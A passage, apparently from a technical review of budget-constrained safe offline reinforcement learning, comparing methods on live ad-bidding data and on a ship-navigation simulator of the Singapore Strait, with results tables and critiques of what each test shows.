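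The reward is the total that advertisers pay. The constraint is that an advertiser's revenue for the day must exceed the target return times the maximum payment, so a target of 3 and a maximum of 100 require revenue above 300. To express this as a cost budget, the researchers count revenue as negative cost and set the limit at −300. Every day therefore starts in violation, but later sales can correct this, which is not possible after a collision in driving. The constraint is strict because it uses the maximum payment instead of the actual one. An advertiser that pays 50 and earns 200 gets a return of 4, but the day still counts as a violation.

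The training data contained about 1.9 billion bidding records from 42,376 advertisers over one month. The evaluation used about 486 million records sampled from 29,660 advertisers, who switched between the competing methods so that differences between advertisers would affect the comparison less.

| Method | Payments compared with BCQ-Lag | Share of trajectories in violation |
|---|---|---|
| TREBI | +7.15% | 14.69% |
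| BCORLE(λ) | +1.55% | 18.66% |
| CPQ | −0.76% | 20.75% |
| BCQ-Sauté | −2.55% | 21.49% |
| BCQ-Lag | 0 | 22.94% |

A trajectory here is one advertiser's successful bids on one day. BCQ-Lag and CPQ are at a disadvantage because they can't take a new budget. The researchers trained each once for the average budget, while actual budgets ranged from 20 to about 2,000. BCORLE(λ) is a better baseline because it can adapt to new budgets. TREBI had about a fifth fewer violations than BCORLE(λ), a difference of four percentage points. With so many advertisers, this is unlikely to be sampling error, although the methods may have affected each other's results by bidding in the same market.

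This was a live deployment with real payments and customers. It is good evidence that one trained planner can serve thousands of budgets without retraining. However, about one in seven trajectories exceeded its limit, which falls short of TREBI's formal goal that every trajectory stay within its limit. The result doesn't carry over directly to robots, whose violations are permanent.

### Ships in the Singapore Strait

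Brahmanage and Kumar tested BCRL, which learns from actions whose estimated cost fits the remaining budget, in a simulator built from about two years of ship-tracking records. The records cover cargo ships and tankers in a crowded part of the Singapore Strait and contain about 14 million transitions. The learned policy steers one ship from a historical starting point while the other ships repeat their recorded movements. The policy receives a reward of 100 for reaching the goal. It also receives a cost of 1 for each ten-second step that brings its ship within 555 metres of another vessel, which experts regard as a close-quarters situation.

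The test used the most congested fifth of the scenarios, with three training runs and 100 episodes for each. The table compares the learned policies with the captains' recorded voyages.

| Controller | Share of steps at close quarters | Voyages that reached the goal | Mean speed (m/s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Captains | 0.30 | 100% | 4.44 |
| BCRL | 0.26 | 88% | 3.65 |
| CAPS | 0.23 | 73% | 5.67 |
| CCAC | 0.11 | 0% | 21.41 |

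BCRL reduced close-quarters time by four percentage points, with a reported spread of three points, but 12 per cent of its voyages did not reach the goal. CCAC had the lowest rate of close-quarters time of the three policies, but it never reached the goal, and its mean speed of about 42 knots is far too fast for a tanker. The test did not include CDT, so it provides no evidence about transformers that follow a budget.

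The test was part simulation and part replay, because the learned ship could leave the captain's route but the other ships could not react to it. A real vessel might give way and prevent an encounter that the simulator counts, or turn in response to an unexpected manoeuvre and create a new one. The test supports the claim that BCRL can learn usable steering from real traffic records, but it does not show that BCRL would be safe among crews who respond.

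The comparison also reports close-quarters rates without checking them against a requested budget. At a rate of 0.26, a voyage of 100 to 150 steps has a cost of roughly 26 to 39, which is within a budget of 40 but over a budget of 20. Running the same trained policy with both budgets would show whether the ship keeps a greater distance when the user allows less cost, without putting a real vessel at risk.
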